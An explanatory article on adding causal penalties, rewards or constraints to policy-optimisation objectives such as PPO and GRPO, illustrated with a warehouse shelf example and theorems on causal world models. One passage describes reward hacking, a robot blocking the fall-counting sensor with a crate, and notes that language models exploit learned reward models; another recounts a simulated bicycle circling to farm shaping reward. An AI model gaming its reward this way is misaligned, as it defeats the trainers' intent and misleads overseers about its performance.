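# Causal constraints as regularisers and auxiliary rewards in policy optimisation

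## What policy optimisation and causal models are

Policy optimisation is the part of machine learning that adjusts an agent's decision rule, called its policy, so that the agent earns more reward. The agent may be a robot that decides where to put a package or a language model that chooses the next word. The reward often depends only on the final result, such as whether the package stayed on the shelf or the answer matched the key. An outcome reward of this kind gives a right answer the same score whether the agent reached it through a right or a wrong belief about causes, so training strengthens both kinds of belief. When circumstances change, the wrong belief starts to produce wrong answers. Researchers have therefore proposed adding a causal term to the training objective, which can be a penalty, an extra reward or a hard limit. Understanding these proposals requires some background on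 how reward changes a policy and how causal models represent cause and effect.

### How reward changes a policy

A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$. The parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the expected total reward $J(\theta)$ large.

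Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, derives the update that most current methods share. The probability of a whole episode is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the policy's choices, and the environment's responses to them. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's choices depend on $\theta$, so everything else drops out of the gradient. What remains is the policy gradient:

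$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than the average action in that state. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The terms that dropped out matter for causal questions because, without them, the update needs no model of how the environment works. A policy can therefore improve for thousands of steps without the procedure using any information about *why* its actions lead to reward.

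Sampling episodes is expensive, and engineers want several updates from each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that doing this naively often produces destructively large changes. Their remedy, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data, and clips that ratio:

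$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action had probability 0.10 before the update, the objective stops rewarding increases above 0.12 when the action turned out well, and decreases below 0.08 when it turned out badly. If an update has moved the probability the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can reverse the change. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, the best variant with a penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and a version with neither averaged −0.39.

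PPO usually estimates the advantage with a second network about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, each response gets a reward $r_i$, and the advantage is the reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

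With outcome rewards, every token of response $i$ gets the same $A_i$, and the update then uses PPO's clipping. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual outcome reward: 1 if a verifier finds the response equivalent to the reference answer, 0 otherwise. This setup is commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A response that reached the right answer through a false causal claim gets +1.73 on every token, including those that state the claim. If all 16 responses are right, or all are wrong, every numerator is zero and the outcome reward contributes nothing for that prompt.

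*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known demonstration. DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero with 16 responses per question, rewarding correct final answers and a required format. They deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which helps explain why outcome rewards are so popular. For the later R1 model, they added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This reward made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance, and it did not depend on whether the reasoning was valid.

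One more term appears in many of these objectives. A policy that chases reward can drift far from the competent model it started as, so trainers often keep a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

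In this formula, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets its weight. PPO for language models normally subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO, as defined in *DeepSeekMath*, adds it directly to the loss. The weight varies a lot in practice. $\beta$ was 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for R1-Zero, whose training also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Lambert notes that many reasoning set-ups now turn the penalty off, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, omits it. The KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference model but contains no information about causes. If the reference model already treats a correlation as a cause, the penalty makes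 that error harder to unlearn.

### Structural causal models and the shelf example

A structural causal model describes a system as a set of variables $V$, each with a rule that produces its value from its direct causes and random background variables $U$. The model consists of $U$, $V$, the set of rules $F$ and a probability distribution over $U$. It can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every standard reinforcement-learning environment encodes such a model, whether or not anyone writes it down.

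Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, sketch a warehouse robot that learns from dropped packages to "avoid red shelves", when a vibrating floor is actually causing the drops. In a variant with invented numbers, half the shelves stand near a loading dock. Red shelves make up 90% of those near the dock and 10% of those far from it, and the rest are blue. Packages fall with probability 0.7 near the dock and 0.1 far from it, whatever the shelf's colour. The causal graph has arrows from location to colour and from location to falling, but none from colour to falling. Location is a confounder, a common cause that makes colour and falling correlate although neither affects the other.

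Someone who only watches the warehouse sees a strong pattern. Nine in ten red shelves are near the dock, so

$$P(\text{fall} \mid \text{red}) = 0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.64$$

and the same sum with the weights swapped gives $P(\text{fall} \mid \text{blue}) = 0.16$. Now suppose a manager repaints a shelf. The notation $do(\text{red})$ means setting the colour from outside, which cuts the arrow from location to colour and leaves every other rule alone. A shelf that somebody has painted red regardless of where it stands is as likely to be near the dock as far from it:

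$$P(\text{fall} \mid do(\text{red})) = 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.40$$

For $do(\text{blue})$ the sum is identical, so repainting changes nothing.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the same contrast for an agent with state $s$, action $a$, reward $R$ and hidden confounder $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s,a)$$

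$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, do(a)] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s)$$

Confounding can reverse the apparent sign of an effect. In one medical example, doctors give aggressive treatment to patients they sense are gravely ill. Those patients do badly anyway, so the treatment looks harmful in the records even though it helps.

If the records include the confounder, an analyst can compute the second sum from observations alone, which is the back-door adjustment. If they don't, somebody generally has to intervene. Chang and Geng count an action as an intervention only if the agent's own control signal sets the variable, independently of its usual causes. A robot that paints shelves by coin flip meets that condition, but one that picks a red shelf does not perform $do(\text{red})$, because picking the shelf also selects its location.

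Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions like these into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues describe as seeing, doing and imagining. For shelf colour, the three levels are as follows.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A package sits on a red shelf. How likely is it to fall? | 0.64 |
| Intervention | Someone paints a shelf red. How likely is a package on it to fall? | 0.40 |
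| Counterfactual | This package fell from a red shelf. Would it have fallen had the shelf been blue? | Certainly |

The counterfactual answer is certain because the package, its location and its luck all stay the same, and colour plays no part in the rule for falling. In general, data from a lower level do not settle questions at a higher one. This is familiar from the warning that correlation does not establish causation, but it is less obvious that experiments can leave counterfactual questions open. For example, we might want to know the probability that a package that fell near the dock would also have fallen far away. If each package has a fixed steadiness, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and falls when that steadiness is below 0.7 near the dock or below 0.1 elsewhere, the probability is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. If luck is instead drawn independently at each location, the probability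 is 0.10. Both models predict the same fall rates for every experiment that places each package once, so no number of such experiments can decide between them. Any method that scores an agent on counterfactuals therefore has to assume something about the rules that determine outcomes.

Suppose a robot now chooses shelves and earns reward for each package that stays up. Choosing at random loses 40% of packages, avoiding red loses 16%, and avoiding the dock loses only 10%. A robot that starts out choosing at random therefore earns more as it shifts towards avoiding red. Avoiding the dock would earn it more still, but the two avoidance rules agree on 90% of the shelves and earn the same reward there. Chang and Geng give a short proof of the general result. If the reward depends only on the answer, two reasoning traces that end in the same answer receive the same reward, so the policy gradient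 does not favour the sound one.

That proof applies only where the two rules give the same answer. On the remaining tenth of the shelves, the blue ones by the dock and the red ones far from it, they give different answers, and avoiding the dock earns more reward. A robot that can see location and meets enough of those shelves may well learn the right rule from outcomes alone, but one whose camera shows only colour cannot. When the manager repaints the whole warehouse at random, avoiding red loses 40% of packages, which is no better than chance, while avoiding the dock still loses 10%.

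### Three meanings of causal coherence

Research on making policies respect causal logic aims for at least three different properties, and a policy can have any one of them without the others.

One is that the agent's predictions match what happens under interventions. A coherent robot expects a fall rate of 0.40 after either repainting. A robot that expects 0.64 and 0.16 fails, even though those forecasts are correct for shelves that nobody has repainted. Checking this requires experiments or a causal model that there is good reason to trust.

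Another causal constraint is that the agent's answers depend on its stated reasoning. Suppose a language model directs the robot and writes, before answering, that a shelf is close to the dock, that the dock shakes the floor, and that the package should go elsewhere. Even if every sentence is true, the model may have based its answer on the shelf's colour. We can test this by intervening on the text. We change the trace to put the shelf far from the dock, let the model answer from there, and see whether the answer changes. A correlation between good reasoning and good answers is weak evidence of dependence, because the prompt is a confounder that influences both, much as location influences both paint and falls. The answer can also depend on bad reasoning. A model that writes "red shelves drop packages" and avoids red shelves for that reason passes this test but fails the one about interventions.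 Chang and Geng state that their method audits the reasoning a model exposes and does not guarantee that this reasoning matches the computation inside the model.

The last sense of coherence is that reward reaches the agent only by permitted causal routes. Suppose the robot's reward depends on a sensor that counts falling packages. The robot can earn reward by placing packages where they stay put, or by parking a crate in front of the sensor. If it blocks the sensor, it may still predict the crate's effect perfectly and say truthfully in its trace that this is why it moved the crate, so it can be coherent in both of the other senses while gaming the reward. This is reward hacking, and trainers already plan around it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning tasks because models tend to exploit them during large-scale training, and confined preference-based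 rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in a later stage for much the same reason. A causal graph can show both of the robot's routes to reward, but the designer has to decide which ones count as cheating.

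## Whether ordinary reward training already teaches cause and effect

The robot in the shelf example could learn to avoid the dock from outcomes alone, as long as it could see location and encountered enough shelves where colour and location conflicted. If reward training generally works like that, a wide enough range of training tasks would weed out beliefs that fail under intervention, and a causal term would be unnecessary. A theorem from 2024 seems to support this view and a slightly older one seems to contradict it, but the two are compatible, and together they give a fairly good idea of when a causal term helps. Both concern only one sense of causal coherence, accurate prediction under interventions. A later section covers the separate finding that outcome reward can leave a model's written reasoning unused.

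### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their setting has a decision $D$, a utility $U$ that scores the result, and a set of environment variables with causal arrows between them. The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with some function of that same value, such as fixing a shelf's colour or adding noise to a sensor. A mixture applies one local intervention with probability $q$ and a different one otherwise. The agent's regret under a change $\sigma$ is the utility it gives up compared with the best policy for the changed environment:

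$$\delta_\sigma = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]$$

Under Richens and Everitt's assumptions, if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences utility. If regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the recovered graph can miss weak arrows but contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

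The proof uses the points at which the agent's choices change. Suppose a shelf shakes hard enough to drop a package with probability 0.7 near the dock and 0.1 far from it, and is otherwise steady. The robot earns 1 for placing a package on a steady shelf, 0 for placing it on a shaking one, and 0.5 for holding on to it. An observer who knows these payoffs but cannot see the shelves tells the blindfolded robot how somebody has changed the warehouse, then records its choice.

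If somebody has painted every shelf red, a well-informed robot places the package, because it expects to earn 0.60. If somebody is shaking every shelf, it holds on to the package. The observer then tells the robot that the shelves will be painted with probability $q$ and shaken otherwise. Placing earns $0.6q$ and holding earns 0.5, so the robot switches between them at $q = 0.5/0.6$, or about 0.83. From that switching point, the observer can work out that shelves painted red shake 40% of the time. If the robot would already rather hold on when the shelves are painted, the observer mixes in steadied shelves instead of shaken ones.

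| Announced change | Mixed with | Choice flips at $q$ | Implied chance of shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shelves red | All shelves shaking | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| All shelves blue | All shelves shaking | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| All shelves near the dock | All shelves steady | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All shelves far from the dock | All shelves shaking | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The flipping point depends on location but not colour, so the observer can tell that location causes the shaking. The full proof repeats this with all the other variables held fixed to identify each variable's direct causes, working backwards from utility to recover the whole graph. A robot that mistook colour's correlation with shaking for causation would expect only 0.36 from a painted-red shelf, so it would keep its package and lose 0.10 each time, which a tight enough regret bound rules out.

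Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 random simulated environments with two hidden variables. They recovered the right graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even when they allowed the agent regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two options. So the result does not depend on near-perfect agents, at least in very small environments.

Some of the assumptions are fairly harmless. The agent is assumed to know which change has occurred, but this only makes its task easier, so an agent that copes with unannounced changes must know at least as much. The proof also assumes that no single policy is best in every environment, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn. It excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments, such as ones where a variable affects the spread of utility but never its average. A more serious restriction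 was that the agent's decision could not affect the environment, which excludes most of reinforcement learning. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under interventions on every environment variable, including ones it cannot observe. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned a causal model, but a less complete one.

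### Many goals in one environment

Ordinary reinforcement learning often keeps the environment the same and varies the task. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know in that case. A goal in their setting is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose the agent achieves every goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability, so that $\delta$ is now a failure rate. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to some next state), with an error of at most

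$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses goals that work like bets. The robot's first move commits it either to "at most $k$ of the next $n$ packages on this shelf will fall" or to "more than $k$ will", and the fall rate it is acting on can be estimated from the value of $k$ at which it switches from one bet to the other. With $P = 0.4$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.07. With $n = 2$, the bound is a useless 0.73. Rare events are also hard to estimate, since for $P = 0.01$ and $n = 101$ the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also show that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its first action, the transition probabilities cannot be inferred from its policy, and the agent can be optimal without a world model.

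They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Two papers relax the assumptions further. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and cannot see the whole state, so acting randomly does not let an agent avoid learning about its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average regret over a set of test goals. It shows that, if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the recovered probabilities are enough to answer interventional questions about that action but not, in general, counterfactual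 ones. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for a single goal is guaranteed to carry $n \log m$ bits of information about its environment, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full model of that environment can have as many as 1,900 free probabilities, so an agent can be perfect at one task and have very little information about what would happen if it did something else.

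Even an agent that can reach every goal may lack some causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that a transition function generally does not reveal which of two simultaneous features of the state, such as colour and location, causes the other. A robot can do every errand excellently in the unaltered warehouse without knowing whether location determines colour or the reverse, but it would need to know once someone started repainting. Adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals, and most reward training mainly tests adaptation to new goals.

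### Why watching is not enough

The opposing case starts from the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021). For almost every causal model, observational data do not determine the answers to all questions about interventions, because some other model fits the same data perfectly but gives different answers.

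The warehouse has such a rival model even if the records include colour, location and every fall. Location influences colour in the original model, whereas colour influences location in the rival because workers send 90% of red shelves to the dock. Both models produce identical records. But if someone paints a shelf red before the workers place it, the fall rate would be 0.40 under the original model and 0.64 under the rival. More records of the same kind can't show which model is right, but an experiment or background knowledge about how the warehouse operates would.

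So no learning algorithm can extract a causal model from data that do not determine one, however large the network. Richens and Everitt draw the same conclusion from their own theorem, describing transfer to new environments as containing a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data and the learner's built-in assumptions together cannot identify the causal model, no procedure can guarantee low regret across all the changes. They give the example of a medical assistant trained on records of symptoms, treatments and diseases. People in the records take painkillers when they feel ill, so painkillers predict illness. That prediction no longer holds for a patient who takes them all the time because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches.

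Language models can acquire some causal knowledge from text, because text contains reports of experiments and explicit claims about causes. A model that learns from the sentence "the trial found that the drug lowered blood pressure" gets interventional information second-hand. The theorem limits what a learner can infer from observations *without* further assumptions or experimental results. Richens and Everitt also cite a 2022 study of a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers edited it, the network's predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike any in training. But Othello is a favourable case, because the list of moves fully determines the board and leaves no room for a hidden confounder.

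### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Hidden confounders cause a more specific problem for models that learn by imitation. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A sequence model trained on recordings of the expert, without access to the expert's knowledge, correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always holds the prize.

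Now the model has to choose. It picks box 1 at random, and then, because everyone who opened box 1 in the recordings found a prize there, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize. The true probability is still one half. The model has treated its own guess as if an informed expert had made it. Writing $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what follows, the mistaken update and the correct one are

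$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The correct version drops the middle factor, because an action that the model chose in ignorance of $\theta$ carries no information about it.

Ortega and colleagues ran the same comparison on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one of three runs that used the mistaken update, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only 5 times and arm 1 was the best. The model kept pulling arm 3 because, under the mistaken update, each pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. A loss multiplies them by $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$, so pulling arm 3 and losing doubles those odds.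 With the correct update, pulling arm 3 and losing cuts them to a third. In all three runs with the correct update, the model had mostly settled on the best arm by the end.

A chatbot's own tokens are actions, and the user's tokens are observations. If the chatbot treats its own earlier guess as something a knowledgeable person wrote, it will grow more confident in that guess. Ortega and colleagues note that this problem persists even if the demonstrations contain every possible sequence of events, because the same hidden facts shaped all of them. Their remedy is to let the model act during training and have the expert say what the right action would have been at each point, which requires an available expert. The problem shrinks when observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

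### What acting adds

Reward training on the agent's own actions removes this error. When a policy samples a box, its choice depends only on what it has seen and on a random number, so the prize's location cannot have influenced the choice. Whichever box it opens, the policy finds a prize half the time, and it learns that its guesses are worth one half. Its rewards therefore estimate $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, do(a)]$ directly, unaffected by another agent's reasons for choosing. Bareinboim and colleagues' introduction to causal reinforcement learning accordingly treats questions about the effects of actions as typical of reinforcement learning.

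The agent learns only about interventions on its own actions this way. Even after a million rounds of picking shelves, a robot can still be wrong about what painting a shelf red would do, because picking a red shelf is a different intervention.

The limitation is more severe for a language model that trains on questions with a verifier. Its only action is to append a token, and it tests only which text earns a reward. It can answer a question about whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but it never gives anyone the drug. Read literally, the 2025 theorem would guarantee that a capable policy has learned how its environment works, and here the environment is a text buffer. Knowledge of drugs has to come from pretraining, from the answer key, or from tasks in which the model runs experiments and sees the results. A model that trains as an agent on real software is less limited, because it can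 change a line of code and observe what breaks.

### When a causal term should help

The robustness theorem assumes an agent that already copes with a wide range of changes and shows what it must know. It does not show that any given training run will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt say explicitly that training across many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the incentive achieves nothing if the training data cannot identify one. The causal hierarchy theorem describes cases where the data cannot, so the two theorems are consistent. The practical question is how strong the incentive is in a given training set.

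In the shelf example, let $d$ be the share of blue shelves that stand near the dock. A robot that avoids red picks a shelf near the dock with probability $d$, and each such pick raises the chance of a fall by 0.6. Avoiding the dock therefore earns $0.6d$ more per package than avoiding red.

| Training warehouse | $d$ | Reward advantage of the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Colour always matches location | 0 | 0 |
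| Matches 99% of the time | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Matches 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Painted at random | 0.50 | 0.30 |

With an advantage of 0.06, the difference reaches two standard errors after roughly 250 packages under each rule. With an advantage of 0.006 it takes about 20,000, and with an advantage of zero no amount of training is enough. A causal term should help most in the upper rows, where training is narrow and the right and wrong rules earn almost the same reward, and it should be redundant in the bottom row. Randomising the paint in half of the 90% warehouses raises the average advantage to 0.18, which may make a causal term unnecessary.

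If designers compute a causal term from the same observations that left the causal question open, the causal hierarchy theorem applies to the term as much as to the policy. The term can add causal information only if it is based on outside knowledge, such as an expert's causal graph, results from extra experiments, or an assumption about which mechanisms stay stable.

A causal term helps with some cases of persistent confounding more than others. When an agent learns from logged decisions, and hidden facts influenced both the decisions and the outcomes, outcome data will mislead it however much it has, and a correction based on sound causal knowledge should help. But for the robot whose camera shows only colour, a term that forced it to ignore colour would raise losses considerably in the original warehouse, from 16% to 40%, and gain nothing after random repainting. Ignoring colour would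 help only if the correlation reversed, so that most blue shelves stood near the dock, in which case the robot would lose 64% by avoiding red.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (July 2026) compared predictive models with and without a causal graph on matched data, then tested the trained models in seven altered environments. The graph made no difference to error outside the training distribution when the models could observe the whole environment. When they could observe only part of it, the correct graph kept errors from spreading. The graph also helped when the layout changed, but had no effect when only the agents' policy changed. Learning robust causal representations from correlated low-level sensors with few interventions proved practically intractable. Because the experiment tested predictive models with the graph built into their structure, it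 is only indirect evidence about adding a causal term to a policy's training objective.

For language models, test scores are harder to interpret. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that large models already reached state-of-the-art accuracy on causal reasoning benchmarks, but that researchers disagreed about whether this was real causal reasoning. Written questions about a familiar topic cannot settle this, since the model may have read the answers. A more informative test, suggested by the flipping-point method, would be to invent a system the model has never read about, announce an intervention, and check whether the model's decisions shift by the right amount. A later section covers Chang's results on causal traps, which bear on how easily a model's causal judgements go wrong.

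## Penalty, extra reward or hard limit: how a causal term changes what is learned

Suppose a designer has the outside causal knowledge that a useful term requires, and has turned it into a score $C$ that is high when the policy behaves coherently. The obvious next step is to add the score to the expected reward:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[C(y)]$$

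Here $R$ is the outcome reward, $y$ is what the policy does or writes, and $\lambda$ is the causal weight. A penalty is the same term with a negative score. The same $C$ and $\lambda$ can produce quite different policies depending on how the trainer computes the gradient, and on some prompts the value of $\lambda$ makes no difference under GRPO.

### Three ways to attach the score

If the score depends on the policy's parameters as well as on its output, the gradient of the causal term has two parts:

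$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[C_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[C_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta C_\theta(y)\big]$$

The left-hand expectation makes high-scoring outputs more likely, while the right-hand one changes the network so that the same outputs score higher. A regulariser uses the right-hand expectation, so the trainer must be able to differentiate $C$, which usually means computing it from the policy's own probabilities or internal activations. An auxiliary reward uses only the left-hand expectation, which needs no derivative of the score, as Lakhani and Pienaar (2025) point out in *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives*. $C$ can therefore come from a simulator, a laboratory experiment or another model's judgement.

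A regulariser gives a gradient even when every sampled output is bad, but the policy may satisfy it in a useless way. Suppose the trainer penalises the warehouse robot that sees only colour by $\lambda$ times the gap between its probabilities of choosing a blue shelf and a red one. Ignoring colour makes that robot drop an extra 24% of its packages, so when $\lambda$ is above 0.24, its best policy is to choose at random and avoid the penalty.

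An auxiliary reward can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces. If none of 16 sampled reasoning traces is sound, no sound trace gets reinforced. Errors in the score also carry over into the learned policy. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates, for each person in a dataset, whether an action left them worse off than an alternative would have, subtracts a penalty for that harm from the recorded outcome, and trains on the adjusted outcomes. The paper proves a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, and this bound includes the error in the harm estimate as a separate term.

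A large enough task reward can also outbid an auxiliary reward. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents that act as caregivers, gives the example of an episode with a goal reward of 8 and a safety violation, which can end up with a higher advantage than a safe episode with a goal reward of 5. If the designer regards some failures as unacceptable at any price, a constraint fits better. It puts a limit $d$ on an expected cost $J_C$, such as the share of responses whose answer ignores the reasoning trace. The standard way to train under such a limit is to turn the weight into a Lagrange multiplier, which moves during training:

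$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big]$$

The trainer alternates between improving the policy and updating $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size. If the limit is 5% and 20% of responses fail, each update raises $\lambda$ by $0.15\eta$. Once the failure rate is below 5%, $\lambda$ falls again, possibly to zero, and the policy stops giving up reward for extra coherence. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) observe in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary penalty is the special case in which $\lambda$ stays fixed. They study robustness to corrupted sensor readings rather than causality, but the observation applies here too.

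The designer now has to choose $d$ instead of $\lambda$. This is usually easier to think about, but if no policy can meet the limit, $\lambda$ keeps growing until the outcome reward hardly affects training. The policy may also break the limit during training, since the multiplier only increases the penalty for violations. A limit on an average also allows all of the remaining 5% of failures to fall on, say, medical questions.

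### When the causal score outweighs the answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the causal score $C$ is added to this reward with weight $\lambda$. Take a wrong answer with $C = 0.9$ and a right answer with $C = 0.1$. At $\lambda = 1$ the wrong answer gets 0.9 in total and the right one 1.1. At $\lambda = 1.5$ the wrong answer gets 1.35 and the right one 1.15, so training favours the wrong answer. The totals are equal at $\lambda = 1/(0.9 - 0.1) = 1.25$, and the wrong answer gets more at any higher weight.

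When $\lambda$ is below 1, every right answer earns more reward than every wrong one, but the causal term can still reduce accuracy because a policy has to choose an approach before it knows whether the answer will be right. Suppose one approach is right 60% of the time with a causal score of 0.1, and another is right 50% of the time with a score of 0.9. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the more accurate approach earns $0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65$ on average and the less accurate one earns $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$. The less accurate approach earns more whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.125, which is a tenth of the value at which the causal term reverses the order of the two finished answers above.

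Whether this is a bad trade depends on what the score measures. If the second approach is the one that still works when circumstances change, it may be worth losing ten points of accuracy on the training distribution. If the score is noisy or easy to game, the designer has given up that accuracy for no benefit.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

One class of extra rewards never forces this trade. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduces it by showing how another kind of bonus can fail. In the example, four states in a row lead to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent can gain 1 per round trip forever by moving back and forth, and has no reason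 to reach the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The experimenters rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point.

The remedy is to charge for the step back exactly what the step forward paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, assign each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, any real number, and add the reward

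$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their theorem is that every optimal policy under the new reward is optimal under the old one, and vice versa. If an episode ends in a state with potential zero, the added rewards telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total changes by an amount that depends only on the agent's starting state. By the same argument, the value of every action in any later state $s$ shifts by $-\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any added transition reward that lacks this form can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

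Most causal rewards do not have this potential-based form. Two responses to one prompt may reach the same answer, one through a sound trace with $C = 0.9$ and the other through an unsound trace with $C = 0.1$. A causal reward should give the sound one a higher reward, but potential-based shaping must add the same total, $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$, to both. The designer could set the potential to the score of the text so far, but the potential must return to zero at the end, so the last step would cancel everything the earlier steps had added.

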